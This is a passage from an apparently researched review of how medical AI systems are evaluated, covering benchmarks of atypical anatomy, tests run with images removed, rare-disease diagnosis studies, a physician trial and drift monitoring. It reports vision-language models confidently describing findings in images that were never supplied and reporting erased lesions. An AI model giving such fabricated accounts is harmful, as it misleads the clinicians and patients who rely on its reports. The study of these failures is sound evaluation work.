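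In the skin-lesion study, how much each ink colour reduced the classifier's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected that colour. Purple and black ink were among the colours that detectors tended to miss, yet they reduced accuracy by 20 and 9 percentage points respectively. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified familiar photographs, while other scores often did better on unfamiliar ones. A hospital may therefore need a separate score for each purpose.

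### Detectors for a stated list of shifts

Fang and colleagues' own answer to the impossibility results is to design different algorithms for different situations. A developer can list the shifts that a detector should catch and test it on each one. The evidence is much stronger for some shifts than for others:

| Shift | Unfamiliar cases tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of image | Other scans and photographs sent to retinal software | 1.000 |
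| Different kind of stain | Lung slides with protein stains | 0.9996 (ZIO) |
| New scanner, same cancer | Tumour images from two other scanners | 0.986–0.998 (Mahalanobis, all layers) |
| Cancer from another organ | Breast, colon and pancreatic adenocarcinoma | 0.951–0.988 (ZIO) |
| Unlisted brain tumour | 118 common and rare types | 0.926 (ZIO) |
| Unlisted lung cancer | Small cell carcinoma and other types | 0.87 (ZIO) |
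| New cancer, same scanner and stain | Two cancer types | 0.715–0.738 (Mahalanobis, all layers) |
| Ink on a skin photograph | Green, purple and black ink | 0.75 or lower (40 detectors) |

These figures come from different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. A laboratory could reasonably use a detector to stop slides with the wrong stain or from the wrong organ, because detection is reliable in those cases and false alarms are easy to resolve. For a type of lung cancer missing from the model's list of diagnoses, a detector would at best be an extra prompt for the pathologist to look more closely.

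A list of shifts can also include only those its designers can name, so good results on all of them would not show whether the detector could flag a tumour type that pathologists have not yet defined.

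## Paired tests on typical and atypical anatomy

Unlike a slide classifier, a vision-language model can name any disease, but it may still give the common answer when the image shows something rare. This is hard to detect with an ordinary test, because a wrong answer could just mean the question was difficult.

In a paired test, a model answers the same question about a typical image and an atypical one. For example, it might count the kidneys in a scan of someone with two and in a scan of someone whose kidneys have fused into one. If it is usually right about the first and wrong about the second, the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference. A model that always answers "two" regardless of the scan scores 100% on the typical scans and 0% on the atypical ones.

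The two scans in a pair come from different people, so the atypical one may also be harder to read. Testers can check this by having people read the same scans.

### AdversarialAnatomyBench

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdversarialAnatomyBench, a paired benchmark first posted in December 2025 and since expanded. It has 34 questions and 100 typical and 100 atypical images, including X-rays, CT and ultrasound scans, and photographs. The atypical images show variations such as extra fingers, fused kidneys or a heart that points to the right.

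The latest version covers 25 models, nearly all released in 2025. Their mean accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students answered the same questions.

| | Typical images | Atypical images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
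| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

The students lost 8 percentage points on the atypical images and GPT-5 lost 36, so the greater difficulty of those images probably explains only a small part of GPT-5's gap. Gemma 3 4B lost only 7 points because it was also poor on typical images, so a small gap does not necessarily mean that a model is good.

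The bias rate is the share of answers on atypical images that would have been correct for typical anatomy. In a horseshoe kidney, the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, so the benchmark's correct answer is one kidney. An answer of "two" counts toward the bias rate, but any other wrong answer, such as "three", does not. On images of fused kidneys, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of all atypical images and had a bias rate of 49.1%, so about seven in eight of its errors matched typical anatomy.

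Horseshoe kidney affects only about one person in 500, so always answering "two" would barely lower a model's average accuracy in ordinary use.

### Larger models, warnings and more reasoning

Mayer and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap:

- **Larger models.** Between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, with 2 billion and 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.
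- **A warning in the prompt.** Telling models that the image might show rare or non-standard anatomy raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models. It lowered the eighth's by 6 points.
- **More reasoning.** Three models had low, medium and high settings for how long they reasoned. Accuracy on atypical images varied by only 1 to 4 points between settings, with no consistent improvement.
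- **An "unsure" option.** Models chose it for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, so they abstained no more often on the images they usually got wrong.

A stronger hint had a much larger effect. The team told models that an image was likely to be atypical, supplied an atypical answer, and asked them to change it only if they saw direct evidence against it. GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images rose from 44% to 95%, because the supplied answer was correct for those images. On typical images, where that answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. A mistaken referral note could plausibly mislead a model in the same way.

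Enlarging the relevant part of an image may help some models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on altered images, most of them non-medical. Crops and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, but helped several open models little or not at all.

### What the anatomy benchmark leaves open

AdversarialAnatomyBench has 100 atypical images for 34 questions, or about three per question. GPT-5 got none right for 16 of the 34 variants, but if it fails on all three images of a variant, its true accuracy on that variant could still be as high as 63%. The overall gap is more reliable, but it depends on how the variants are weighted. For GPT-5, it grows from 36 to 46 points if every variant counts equally.

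The questions also test simple perception. Mayer and colleagues chose them so that a model could not fail for lack of medical knowledge, and the students' results show that most of the answers are visible in the images. Diagnosing a rare cancer can be harder. For example, a slide with an ordinary stain may not contain enough information to identify a NUT carcinoma.

To see whether the errors would affect treatment, the researchers wrote two-option clinical questions for 70 of the images. One asked whether a single newborn resuscitation team was enough for a delivery, which depended on how many babies the ultrasound showed. The gap reversed, with GPT-5 scoring 89% on atypical images and 23% on typical ones. Its average across the two halves was 56%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy,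 so the high score on those images does not show that they recognised it.

### Answers about images that do not exist

A model can also do well on an image test without seeing the images. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford gave models 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The team calls these descriptions mirages.

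They then ran four models on six public benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio, called the mirage score, includes correct guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

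In another experiment, the team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is harder to explain by luck, so the wording of the questions and answer options must have contained strong clues.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for mirages. If the text predicts most answers, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. Training data also lack examples with a missing image, so the model doesn't learn to decline. Instead, it answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro's mirages in medicine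 were more often diseases than normal results.

Later models differ widely in how often they diagnose a missing image. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested three models released in 2026 with prompts that falsely said an image was attached, varying the patient's stated age, sex and race. When the patient was a 32-year-old Black man asking about a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses and Claude Opus 4.7 in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no diagnosis. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, so the guess has some statistical basis. But a benchmark that supplied the patient's age and race could credit a model with recognising sarcoidosis on an X-ray it had not used.

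### Checking whether a test of rare findings needs the images

A benchmark that contains only images of rare findings is especially easy to score well on without using the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) included 452 yes-or-no questions about findings that were all present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on these questions, higher than the models that used the X-rays. It scored 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of present and absent findings.

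The same problem would affect a test that asks whether NUT carcinoma is present when every slide shows it. The tester would need to ask the same question about slides of other tumours, preferably from the same laboratory. Running the test without the slides would show how well the model can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues found that this check works best if the tester doesn't mention that the images are missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on most kinds of question when told to guess without an image than when it answered as if there were one. Testers who explicitly ask a model to guess could therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text.

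Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the method also discards many sound questions.

The remaining questions are also biased against the models. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaning had removed the questions the model guessed correctly from the text and kept those it guessed wrong. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

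In a more direct check, Lotfinia and colleagues kept every question but replaced each X-ray with another patient's for which the correct answer was the opposite. Three of the five multimodal models clearly used the images, but those three changed only 48–54% of their previously correct answers, when they should have changed all of them.

### Paired tests of models released in 2026

Two studies from November 2026 apply the paired approach to newer models. Their images differ from those in AdversarialAnatomyBench, so the results do not show whether models have become better at recognising unusual anatomy.

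Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used image-editing software to erase lesions such as polyps and breast masses. In a control version, the software made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The main measure compares the two:

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased lesions not reported − share of intact lesions not reported in the control version

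A model scores 0 if it always reports a lesion or never reports one. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They still reported 41–62% of the erased lesions as present.

Some of those reports may have been reasonable, since two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is strongest for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings more often indicated that the polyp was gone, yet the models still reported 45% of erased polyps.

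Gurram also trained a small model on edited images. The model reported only 9.6% of erased lesions, but it missed all 48 collapsed lungs in a separate collection. Gurram attributes the misses to the first stage of training, which included only four images of collapsed lungs, and to a later stage that made the model less likely to report findings. After retraining with more cases, the model found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients. Training a model not to report absent findings can therefore make it miss real ones that were rare in its training data.

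Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, found the opposite error, with models reporting signs of rare diseases in photographs of harmless features. For each of 40 conditions, the Harvard team paired a real chest X-ray with two synthetic photographs of the same person, one showing a sign of the disease and the other showing something similar but usually harmless.

The table gives the share of the harmless-looking photographs in which each model reported a significant abnormality that was not there.

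| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. When also given an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, it described the nails as thickened and discoloured, which would fit yellow nail syndrome, a rare condition.

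With 40 photographs per model, the increase for Gemini could be due to chance. Another AI model scored the answers, and synthetic photographs may contain flaws that clinicians did not notice. An X-ray that matched the photograph reduced the share of photographs in which a model missed a real sign from 7.5–27.5% to 2.5–12.5%, a benefit that a model would lose if it ignored context.

### Changing the answer options

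In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options can affect a model's score as much as the image does. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required an image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The Microsoft team then replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, which suggests that the original options contained clues or were familiar from training. With images, its score rose to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. A test of NUT carcinoma would similarly be much easier if the alternatives were skin diseases than if they included small cell carcinoma.

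For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text but replaced the image with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in text-only medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice for 68 of the questions. In tests in March and April 2025, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 81% to 43%. The four other models also lost accuracy.

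These questions resemble a case whose diagnosis is missing from a classifier's labels, except that the models had the option to reject every listed answer. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. However, rejecting every listed answer may also be harder than recognising a correct one, and Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions for comparison.

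## Language models on rare-disease diagnosis

It is hard to say which diseases are missing from a language model's training data, because developers use a large part of everything people have written. The data probably includes papers on NUT carcinoma, for example, but it will not include the case of a new patient with the disease, and that patient's doctor will describe the case in different words from the papers.

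A model can fail on a disease even when its training text describes it. The models that counted two kidneys in scans of fused ones had presumably been trained on text that described horseshoe kidneys.

### Why published cases make poor test questions

Many tests of rare-disease diagnosis use case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient in a medical journal. RareArena, a collection that several research teams use, takes its cases from reports in a free archive of medical papers. A language model's training text may include the same reports and their diagnoses, which researchers call contamination, so a correct answer could come from memory.

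Rewording a case report only partly addresses contamination, because an unusual combination of findings can still identify the report. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested a model called RaDaR on reworded RareArena cases and on private records from four hospitals in China and Singapore. They acknowledge that even these tests do not fully rule out contamination.

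Case reports are also tidier than ordinary hospital records, which contain irrelevant symptoms, false leads and gaps. The doctor who writes a case report already knows the diagnosis and can select the findings that support it.

In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models on 1,025 published cases from RareArena and 590 cases from a database of US hospital notes. Their model, RareDxR1, ranked the right disease first in 55.5% of the published cases and 49.0% of the hospital cases. GPT-4o fell from 41.7% to 29.2%, but Qwen3, a small general model, rose from 32.7% to 40.3%. The two sets differ in diseases as well as source, so these changes do not measure contamination.

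### How the tests score an answer

Models usually return a ranked list of diseases, and the standard score is recall@*k*:

recall@*k* = cases with the correct disease among the first *k* answers ÷ all cases

RareDxR1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 55.5% of the RareArena cases (recall@1) and among its top ten in 75.3% (recall@10). In about one case in five, a doctor would therefore have had to look past the first diagnosis to find the correct one.

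Scores also depend on which names count as the same disease. Jiang and colleagues accepted synonyms from three medical reference sources. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers on RareArena and gave credit for a broader term only if it covered fewer than ten diseases. An answer more specific than the reference diagnosis scored zero.

Recall ignores false alarms, so a model tested only on patients with rare diseases is not penalized for always suggesting rare ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*, report that even advanced models confuse common diseases with rare ones and can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same case. Their system, Hygieia, first estimates whether the disease is common or rare. They say it outperformed physicians, but one of their hospital test sets had only five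 patients, so one case could change the score by 20 percentage points.

### Diseases with few or no training cases

Jiang and colleagues sorted their RareArena results by how many training cases had the same disease. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model.

| Training cases of the disease | Test cases | RareDxR1, recall@1 | RareDxR1, recall@10 | DeepSeek-R1, recall@1 | DeepSeek-R1, recall@10 |
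|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 28.9% | 50.0% | 19.2% | 28.9% |
| 1–18 | 544 | 43.4% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 69.2% | 88.3% | 51.3% | 65.7% |

RareDxR1 did worst on diseases with no training cases, but so did DeepSeek-R1, which the team had not trained on the same data. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the diseases themselves, which may be harder to diagnose or less written about. The estimate for unseen diseases is also rough because it is based on only 52 cases, of which RareDxR1 ranked 15 correctly (29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 42%).

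RareDxR1 may have had a textbook description of an "unseen" disease but no example patient. The team had also trained it on questions and answers about rare diseases, drawn from databases and papers, and these may have covered some of the same diseases.

To make up for missing patient cases, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn lists of typical symptoms from Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, into 104,666 invented case histories. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding invented cases raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on diseases that had no real training cases. RaDaR's training set covers 5,877 rare diseases, but nearly 2,000 others are still missing because the databases did not describe their symptoms well enough to invent cases.

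A model can also look up what its training lacks. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a written diagnostic procedure and tools for searching medical databases. This system, liteOdyssey, ranked the correct diagnosis first (recall@1) in 59.3% of 1,243 public cases, compared with 26.5% for the same model working from memory. The gain was largest, from 10.7% to 60.7%, for diseases that the team could not link to an Orphanet entry, many of which were probably described only recently. Searching also risks contamination, because it could turn up the paper that a test case came from unless the testers block it.

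### Symptom lists and clinical notes

Older diagnostic programs need a patient's symptoms as standard codes from a vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. Language models can use the codes or the doctor's own notes. Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR both kinds of input for patients at three Chinese hospitals:

| Hospital | Cases | Recall@5, full notes | Recall@5, symptom codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
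| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% |

The team's review of individual cases suggests that converting notes to codes introduced errors and lost important details. Good codes can still work well. On RareBench, whose cases already come as codes, an older statistical program called LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any language model in the comparison.

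The notes may also have contained hints about the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cut each record just before the first mention of the diagnosis, but the remaining text could still show which tests the doctors had ordered. Elsewhere in the study, they treated an order for a disease-specific test as evidence that doctors already suspected the disease.

Results were much lower for patients whom ordinary doctors had failed to diagnose. Nguyen and colleagues tested liteOdyssey on 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme that had eventually diagnosed them all. Using GPT-5.3, the system ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of cases and included it in its first five answers in 31.8%. GPT-5.3 alone ranked the right disease first in 16.7%, so liteOdyssey's advantage was about four percentage points, or about 19 patients, compared with 33 points on public cases.

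### 376 unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

In a study published in June 2026, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used a language model on patients for whom they had no diagnosis. The patients had already had genetic sequencing and specialist review. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the procedure:

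1. The team prepared a file for each patient, with symptom codes, basic details and a filtered table of genetic variants. Most files included data from both parents.
2. The model, o3 Deep Research, searched the scientific literature and proposed genetic explanations, with its evidence.
3. At least two team members reviewed each candidate, using the rules by which clinical laboratories classify variants.
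4. If the variant qualified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had to confirm it.

The team counted a diagnosis only after all these steps, once the patient's doctors had given the family the result.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
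| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

Other doctors had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records the team used did not include them. These seven are still evidence that the model can find correct answers. The other 11 were new, for a yield of 2.9%.

The researchers did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, one of the study's leaders, says the model usually suggested between two and six genetic changes per case, and sometimes none was right. If that held for all 376 cases, the model made roughly 750 to 2,250 suggestions, of which about one in 40 to one in 125 led to a diagnosis. Some of the others may still prove correct. For example, the model linked one patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin colour, to the gene S1PR1, and the team is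 still investigating.

The 4.8% is a yield, the share of all cases that ended in a diagnosis. To calculate accuracy, the researchers would need to know how many patients had a diagnosis findable from the data. Some may have no single-gene disease, and others may have a variant in a gene not yet linked to disease. The model found half of the findable diagnoses if 36 patients had one, but only a tenth if 180 did.

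The yield also depends on which cases the team included. It would have been 9.1% without the sudden-death cases. Specialists had already solved the easier cases, so a low yield among the rest does not mean the model would do badly on new patients.

On solved cases, the model gave the right answer in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients in one group and 45 of 57 in another. But the researchers had used these cases to improve their instructions to the model, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

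The study did not compare the model with specialists re-examining the same files without AI. Some diagnoses had become possible only because scientists had since linked a gene to a disease, and a specialist with enough time might have found them too. The model's clearest potential advantage is speed. It took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). Reviewing its suggestions takes more time, which the team did not record. OpenAI supported the study, and its foundation is funding the next stage.

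### A randomised trial with 84 physicians

In a January 2026 trial, Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR helps doctors diagnose rare diseases. They recruited 84 physicians in internal medicine, paediatrics and neurology from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Each diagnosed five real rare-disease cases from Peking Union, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but was told not to use any language model. The other group could use the internet and RaDaR.

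| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| High confidence when wrong | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis for every five cases. The researchers assigned physicians at random and gave both groups the same sets of cases, so the result is good evidence that access to the model caused the improvement. The control group could not use an ordinary chatbot, so the result does not show that a specialised model is better than one.

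The physicians who used RaDaR made fewer errors but were more often confident when they were wrong. The percentages imply that they gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 60 of 180 cases, compared with 39 of 200 in the control group. A confident mistake could do more harm than an uncertain one, because the doctor may see no need for further tests.

The trial did not measure performance on the diseases missing from RaDaR's training set. It also included no patients with common diseases, so it could not show whether the model leads doctors to suspect rare diseases in people who do not have them.

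### Whether the models widen the search

The trial and one of the Boston cases, a child with early psychosis, support the view that language models widen the range of diseases a doctor considers. In the child's case, the model flagged a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 as a possible sign of a missing stretch of DNA that was not in the table of variants. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. The child also had heart and immune problems, which a psychiatrist and a cardiologist might have considered separately.

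Chen and colleagues found similar signs in the past records of 113 patients. For each visit, they gave RaDaR the information available by then and asked for up to ten possible diseases. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the correct disease at an earlier visit than the one when doctors first recorded suspecting it. In 13%, it never listed the correct disease. However, every list of ten includes at least nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers did not count the tests doctors might have ordered to rule them out.

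A more sceptical view is that the models succeed because experts have already gathered and described the cases. The "early" visits in that study took place at specialist centres, on average more than three years after symptoms began, and 96% of the patients had already sought help elsewhere. In Boston, the researchers had chosen the symptom codes and narrowed each patient's variants from about 500,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000. Cathy Shyr, who also worked on liteOdyssey, said in an article by Vanderbilt University Medical Center that models had done well on case challenges that experts had prepared, but that researchers had done little to test them on rare diseases.

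In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 general models diagnose when information is incomplete, using 29 standard cases that were not specifically about rare disease. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. But when asked earlier for a list of possible diagnoses, every model failed on more than 80% of the questions.

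That failure rate overstates how poorly the models performed. According to 2 Minute Medicine, any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, so a useful list with one omission could score the same as a useless one. The researchers also ran the tests in 2025, before the newest models were released.

RaDaR showed a milder version of the same pattern in rare disease. On RareArena, its recall@5 was 42.5% when the case description stopped before any diagnostic tests and 70.3% when it included everything up to the final diagnosis.

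Both groups of physicians in the trial worked from the same prepared cases, so the sceptical view does not account for the result, though it does limit where the result applies. There is reasonably good evidence that a model can help once someone has assembled a detailed record and suspects a rare disease. The evidence is much weaker for a first appointment, where the notes are short and most patients have common conditions.

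## Detecting a change in the patients a system sees

A hospital that has tested a system on its own patients still needs to know when its patient population changes. Drift monitoring looks for such changes by running statistical tests on incoming cases. Most of these tests don't need confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital can run them every day, before anyone knows whether the system's answers were right.

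### From incoming cases to an alarm

A typical monitor works in five steps:

1. **Choose a reference period**, preferably one in which the hospital measured the system's accuracy.
2. **Reduce each case to numbers.** These can be recorded details such as age and scanner model, the features a network calculates from the image, or the system's own outputs.
3. **Collect a window of new cases**, such as the last 30 days.
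4. **Compare the two groups with a two-sample test.** The test measures how much the groups differ, and how often chance would produce a difference that large if both came from the same population.
5. **Set an alarm level.** A difference beyond this level prompts someone to investigate.

The usual threshold of p < 0.05 is too lenient for daily tests, because it would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time and set limits that keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting real changes as quickly as possible.

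### Tests on one feature, all features and the outputs

Statisticians have long had good tests for detecting a change in a single measurement, but an image contains thousands. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing images before testing them, and later medical studies built on their methods.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For any value *z*, it takes the share of cases at or below *z* in each group, and it looks for the value at which the two shares differ most:

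test statistic = largest value of |share of reference cases ≤ *z* − share of new cases ≤ *z*|

If 40% of the reference X-rays but 60% of the new ones fall below a given brightness, the statistic is at least 0.2. As with tests on many subgroups, a monitor that tests many features separately needs a stricter threshold for each.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features, so it can also detect a change in how features vary together. It first gives every pair of cases a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between their features grows:

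MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10. To test whether chance could explain that, the software pools the cases, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 999 times. If 20 of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 20) ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.021.

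A test on model outputs needs no extra network, because the classifier has already reduced each image to a few probabilities. The monitor can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each label's probability, or a chi-squared test on how often the classifier chose each label.

Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs that they had altered. Testing each output probability separately worked best overall. With 10,000 new images, this approach detected 86% of shifts that affected every image but only 66% of shifts that affected one image in ten. For shifts that affect few cases, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead.

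### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

In early 2020, hospitals began to X-ray patients with COVID-19, a disease that no existing system had a label for. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used this change to test drift monitoring in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020, from 78,542 patients at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada.

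The team drew 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, with 30 days between them, and moved the windows forward through time. If a window had too few images, they lengthened it. They combined each image's features with the classifier's outputs and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the two windows. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and later the end of the first wave, each after a delay of unstated length. The classifier's AUC, averaged over its findings, barely changed.

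The stable AUC does not mean that the classifier could recognise COVID-19, which was not among the 14 findings used to score it. A program had produced the reference labels for those findings from radiologists' reports. The alarm does not show that the test detected a new disease either, because patients with other conditions were staying away from hospital at the same time, which also changed the mix of X-rays.

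*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise figure for the delay. The study covered all 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021, about 3,700 per 30 days on average. Its monitor combines recorded details, image features and model outputs into a single measure of distance from the reference period. The team used a distance instead of a p-value because, with thousands of images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

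Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. The monitor, which checked a 30-day window of patients each day, had raised no alarm in the 234 windows before that date. It missed the next 27 and raised its first alarm on about 6 April. Because each window covered 30 days, the first ones after the declaration still contained many patients from before the pandemic. Shorter windows would allow faster detection but give noisier results.

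Accuracy changed at this hospital, but not always in the same direction. The table shows how often the AUC for a finding stayed within its normal range, meaning within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Windows in normal range, no alarm | Windows in normal range, during alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
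| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

The AUC fell for enlarged hearts but rose for lung opacity, and averaging across findings can hide such opposite changes. The drop for enlarged hearts may have come mainly from a change in how X-rays were taken, rather than from the virus itself. The share taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020.

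In a third study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used hospital records instead of images. They monitored a model that predicts deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Comparisons over a long period can therefore miss a temporary change.

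### What an alarm means for accuracy

Many changes in the data do no harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the features of chest X-rays only in ways that two classifiers' final layers ignore, so the outputs stayed the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) still raised an alarm for all six alterations when computed on the features, but for none when computed on the outputs.

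The team also applied 30 visible changes, such as blur and altered brightness. The feature test flagged 97% of them and the output test flagged 52%. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted how much the accuracy of those probabilities would worsen, but a feature test better predicted losses in AUC. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tissue images, where a model's confidence tracked its performance more closely than a test on the inputs did.

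These results favour monitoring outputs when the diseases are familiar, but this method can easily miss a new disease. If a classifier confidently labels NUT carcinomas as small cell carcinoma, as in the earlier softmax example, a test on the outputs would at most detect a slight rise in small cell diagnoses.

### How a rare type disappears in the average

Tests on features can miss a rare type too, because it affects so few cases. Suppose a monitor tracks the average of one feature, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, the number of new cases it needs is:

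*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (change in the average)²

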